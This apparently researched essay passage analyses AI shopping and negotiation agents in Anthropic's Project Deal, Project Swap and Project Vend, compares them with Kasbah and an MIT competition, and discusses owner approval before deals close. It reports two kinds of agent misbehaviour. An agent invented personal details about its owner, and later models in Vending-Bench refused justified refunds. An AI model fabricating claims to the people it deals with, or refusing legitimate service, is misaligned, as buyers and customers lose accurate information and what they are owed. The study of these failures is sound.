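Free conversation also let the agents make things up. While arranging the day with the dog, one agent apologised for a late reply, saying it had been busy moving into a new place and now had a chair with a long story behind it. Anthropic suspects the model was imitating a person online. The invention did no harm, and the day with the dog went ahead. But an agent that invents details about its owner could also, when selling a bicycle, invent a repair or a reason for the sale, and the buyer might rely on it.

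In the best-known mistake, a participant came to collect his goods and found that his agent had bought him the exact snowboard he already owned. Anthropic found it uncanny that the agent had modelled his taste so accurately, but a second snowboard is worth much less to someone who already has the same one.

This error was possible because the instructions for buying were less specific than those for selling. Sellers gave an asking price and a minimum for their items, much as they would have on Kasbah. Buyers described their interests, and the agent had to decide which of several hundred listings matched them and what each was worth.

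### Learning what a person wants

In *Agent-mediated Electronic Commerce*, a survey of the early systems, Guttman, Moukas and Maes of MIT argue that agents are better suited to a purchase when preferences are easier to express and a poor decision carries less risk. Language models seem to make preferences much easier to express, since anyone can describe what they like, but the description may still leave out most of what the agent needs to know.

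Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) measured how much an agent learns from a short conversation. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read, and sent an agent to trade for a book they would enjoy. Each person also ranked ten books, and the agent tried to predict the ranking. The agent put 61% of the pairs of books in the same order as its owner, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

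Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short chat. But if the owner's enjoyment and the agent's estimates both follow bell curves, an agent this accurate will improve on a random choice of book by only about a third as much as the owner would. Bargaining skill can't make up the difference, because the agent would be bargaining for the wrong book. This agrees with what happened on the trading floors, where the agents traded well and the results fell short mainly because of what the agents didn't know about their owners.

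A longer interview might help, but it takes up the time that the agent was supposed to save. Ranking ten books is quick, but the equivalent in Project Deal would have been to value each of more than 500 listings, after which the owner would hardly need an agent to choose. It would be quicker to look at the listings first and then ask only about the likely purchases. An interviewer who didn't know that a snowboard was for sale, for example, would have had little reason to ask whether the owner already had one.

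A vague request can leave unclear how hard an agent should search, even when the agent knows what to look for. Suppose a shop sells 500 grams of coffee for $8 and a kilogram for $14. The larger bag costs less per gram, but the agent has to open the product page to find its weight. In *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices when product details were costly*, Nordqvist (2026) describes an experiment in which Wadi and Ma tested eight language models in a simulated shop. The agents were less likely to choose the lowest unit price when the instruction was vague and inspecting product details carried an artificial cost.

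Stopping early is sensible when the likely saving isn't worth the effort of checking another page. But a vague request doesn't specify how the agent's owner would weigh that effort against a better price, whereas an instruction to find the lowest price per gram at least specifies what to compare.

### A shop that could sell anything

In Project Vend, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran an office shop in 2025 under a broad mandate that covered the whole business. Anthropic told the agent, called Claudius, to make a profit and said it didn't have to limit itself to snacks and drinks.

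At times Claudius used this freedom well, doing things that a vending program with a fixed product list could not have done. When an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, it began taking orders for what it called "specialty metal items". It announced a pre-order service after another employee suggested one, and it quickly found two suppliers of a Dutch chocolate milk that someone had requested.

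Claudius quoted prices for metal cubes without finding out what they cost, and sold them at a loss. Kasbah required owners to enter a minimum price before a selling agent started work, so an agent with a sensible minimum could not make this mistake. Claudius had to recognise for itself that each new product needed a minimum price. A later procedure made it check costs before quoting, which served the same purpose as Kasbah's required minimum.

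Other failures had less to do with the wording of the mandate. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. An instruction to make a profit is clear enough to show that it should have pursued the sale. Claudius also gave Anthropic's staff a 25% discount. When an employee pointed out that they made up about 99% of its customers, Claudius agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

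Later Claude models had the opposite fault in Vending-Bench, refusing customers justified refunds. Neither mandate specified how much profit the agent should sacrifice to treat customers well, so the agents had to decide this themselves.

### Opus against Haiku

Participants in Project Deal's mixed markets received models at random, so Anthropic could measure what the better model was worth. It also compared participants who had asked for aggressive bargaining with those who hadn't. An asterisk in the table marks a statistically significant difference.

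| Outcome | Opus instead of Haiku | Aggressive instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | +2.07* | – |
| Chance that a listed item sells | +6.6 points | +5.2 points |
| Price received as seller | +$2.68* | +$0.95, allowing for the asking price |
| Price paid as buyer | −$2.45* | +$0.56 |

The price differences are large for a market where the median item cost $12. Each participant took part in about 5.4 deals in the real market, so at roughly $2.50 a deal, the weaker model would have cost its owner about $14. It also failed to make some deals.

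Two items that both models sold show how this happened. Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and sold it for $65 after several buyers bid. Haiku asked $40 for the same ruby and let a buyer bargain it down to $35. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle from Opus and $38 for it from Haiku. The ruby sales fit the earlier finding that a high opening price helps the seller, but the average difference between the models was much smaller than in these two cases.

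Anthropic also reports that items cost $24.18 on average when Opus sold to Haiku and $18.63 when Opus sold to Opus. The $5.55 gap exaggerates a Haiku buyer's disadvantage because the two groups of deals involved different goods. The $2.45 in the table comes from comparing prices of the same items. Anthropic acknowledges that even this figure could be somewhat too high if Opus was better at finding bargains.

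The owners didn't seem to notice. They rated each deal's fairness from 1 to 7, where 1 meant it favoured one side, 7 meant it favoured the other and 4 was the midpoint. Opus's deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. The owners also didn't report significantly more satisfaction with Opus's deals.

These averages may hide Opus's advantage. If 1 meant unfair to the buyer and 7 unfair to the seller, that advantage would push the rating one way when Opus bought and the other way when it sold, and the two effects would cancel out. Participants also ranked their results from all four markets before they knew which was real, which avoids this problem. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result.

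Such a split could easily be due to chance. The difference would have been statistically significant only if at least 20 of the 28 had preferred Opus, so the survey could have missed a moderate preference, though not an obvious one. The participants may also have cared more about which things they got than about a few dollars, and a better bargainer isn't necessarily better at guessing that someone wants a particular book.

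The researchers could judge their agents by comparing four outcomes side by side. Someone who sends a single agent into a real market sees only the price it got, so a seller who receives $38 for a broken bicycle cannot know that another agent would have got $65.

### Did the instructions matter?

One participant told his agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first", while another wanted his colleagues to think of him as nice. According to Anthropic, these differences had no significant effect on sales or prices. In the MIT negotiation competition, by contrast, agents with different prompts got clearly different results, and the more dominant agents claimed more value in the deals they completed.

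The MIT entrants and Anthropic's employees had very different aims when they wrote their instructions. The MIT entrants wanted to win and revised their prompts after trying them out, and the winning prompt laid out a whole procedure for preparing for a negotiation. Anthropic's employees answered a few questions about their belongings and couldn't revise anything after seeing their agents work. A remark about haggling hard gives a capable model little new information, whereas a procedure may change what it does first.

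The two studies also varied different things. All the MIT agents ran on GPT-4o mini, so differences between models could not affect the ranking. Project Deal randomly assigned two models of very different ability, but it only observed the instructions people gave. Claude then read the interviews and classified participants as aggressive or not, a far coarser measure than the MIT scores from 0 to 100.

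Anthropic's result is weaker evidence than it first appears that prompting makes little difference. Items from aggressive sellers sold for about $6 more, but most of that difference disappeared once Anthropic controlled for their asking prices, which were about $26 higher on average. Some of these sellers may have owned better things. But a high asking price is also one of the main ways to bargain aggressively, and the agent learned it from its owner. Controlling for asking price therefore leaves only the influence of the remaining instructions.

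The estimate for buyers is also imprecise. Its p-value implies a margin of error of almost $4 in either direction, so the study could have missed a $3 saving from aggressive instructions, which is more than the $2.45 that Opus saved. Anthropic points out that its agents followed other instructions faithfully, such as one to talk like a cowboy. But bargaining well is harder than that, and an agent that can talk like a cowboy may still bargain badly.

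Project Swap provides a better test, because Anthropic reran every trading floor dozens of times and varied both the models and the instructions. The model again affected how well the agents negotiated more than the instructions did. That result depends on which models and instructions were compared, though. Two models of nearly equal ability would differ less, and prompts as elaborate as the MIT winner's might differ more. Anthropic also cites a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra in which how people prompted their agents did affect the agents' performance. Running the MIT entrants' prompts on several models of different ability would show how much each factor contributes.

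Anthropic ran these experiments with its own models and its own staff, who had volunteered, worked together and received $100 each. These participants had reason to be friendly to one another and were probably more patient with Claude than most people would be. Of those Anthropic asked, 46% said they would pay for such a service, but that figure may not hold for the general public.

Random assignment of models to owners from the same staff makes the price comparison more reliable than the survey. The comparison covers only Claude models dealing with other Claude models, but earlier negotiation studies with models from several companies also found that a weaker agent costs its owner money. *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* (Roberts, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini and Meta's Muse scored highest in Visa's shopping test, so the choice of agent also matters outside bargaining.

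### Asking the owner before closing

Kasbah's users could require an agent to get their approval before it closed a deal. Project Deal deliberately left this step out, and Anthropic says that real agents should not operate that way. Approval would have taken little effort, since the average participant would have had five or six deals to confirm, and the owner of the snowboard would have immediately rejected a second one.

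Approval works for mistakes that the owner can recognise. It would have helped the seller of the bicycle less, because that seller could well have accepted $38. It also becomes a burden if the agent makes hundreds of small purchases, and people who confirm deals all day may stop reading them. An agent could ask only when a purchase is expensive, hard to return or unlike anything the owner mentioned. The owner can set a price threshold in advance, but the agent has to judge whether a purchase is unusual. The agent that bought the snowboard presumably judged it to be a good match.

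Kasbah users could also see which agents their own agent had contacted and what prices those agents had offered, and could change their agent's limits at any time. Chavez and Maes expected this to show people when they were asking too much or too little. Such a record would reveal some of a language-model agent's weaknesses, such as announcing its budget in its first message, but not necessarily that its opening price was too low. Haiku asked $40 for the ruby, so buyers had no reason to offer more, and nothing in the record would have suggested to the owner that the ruby could sell for $65.
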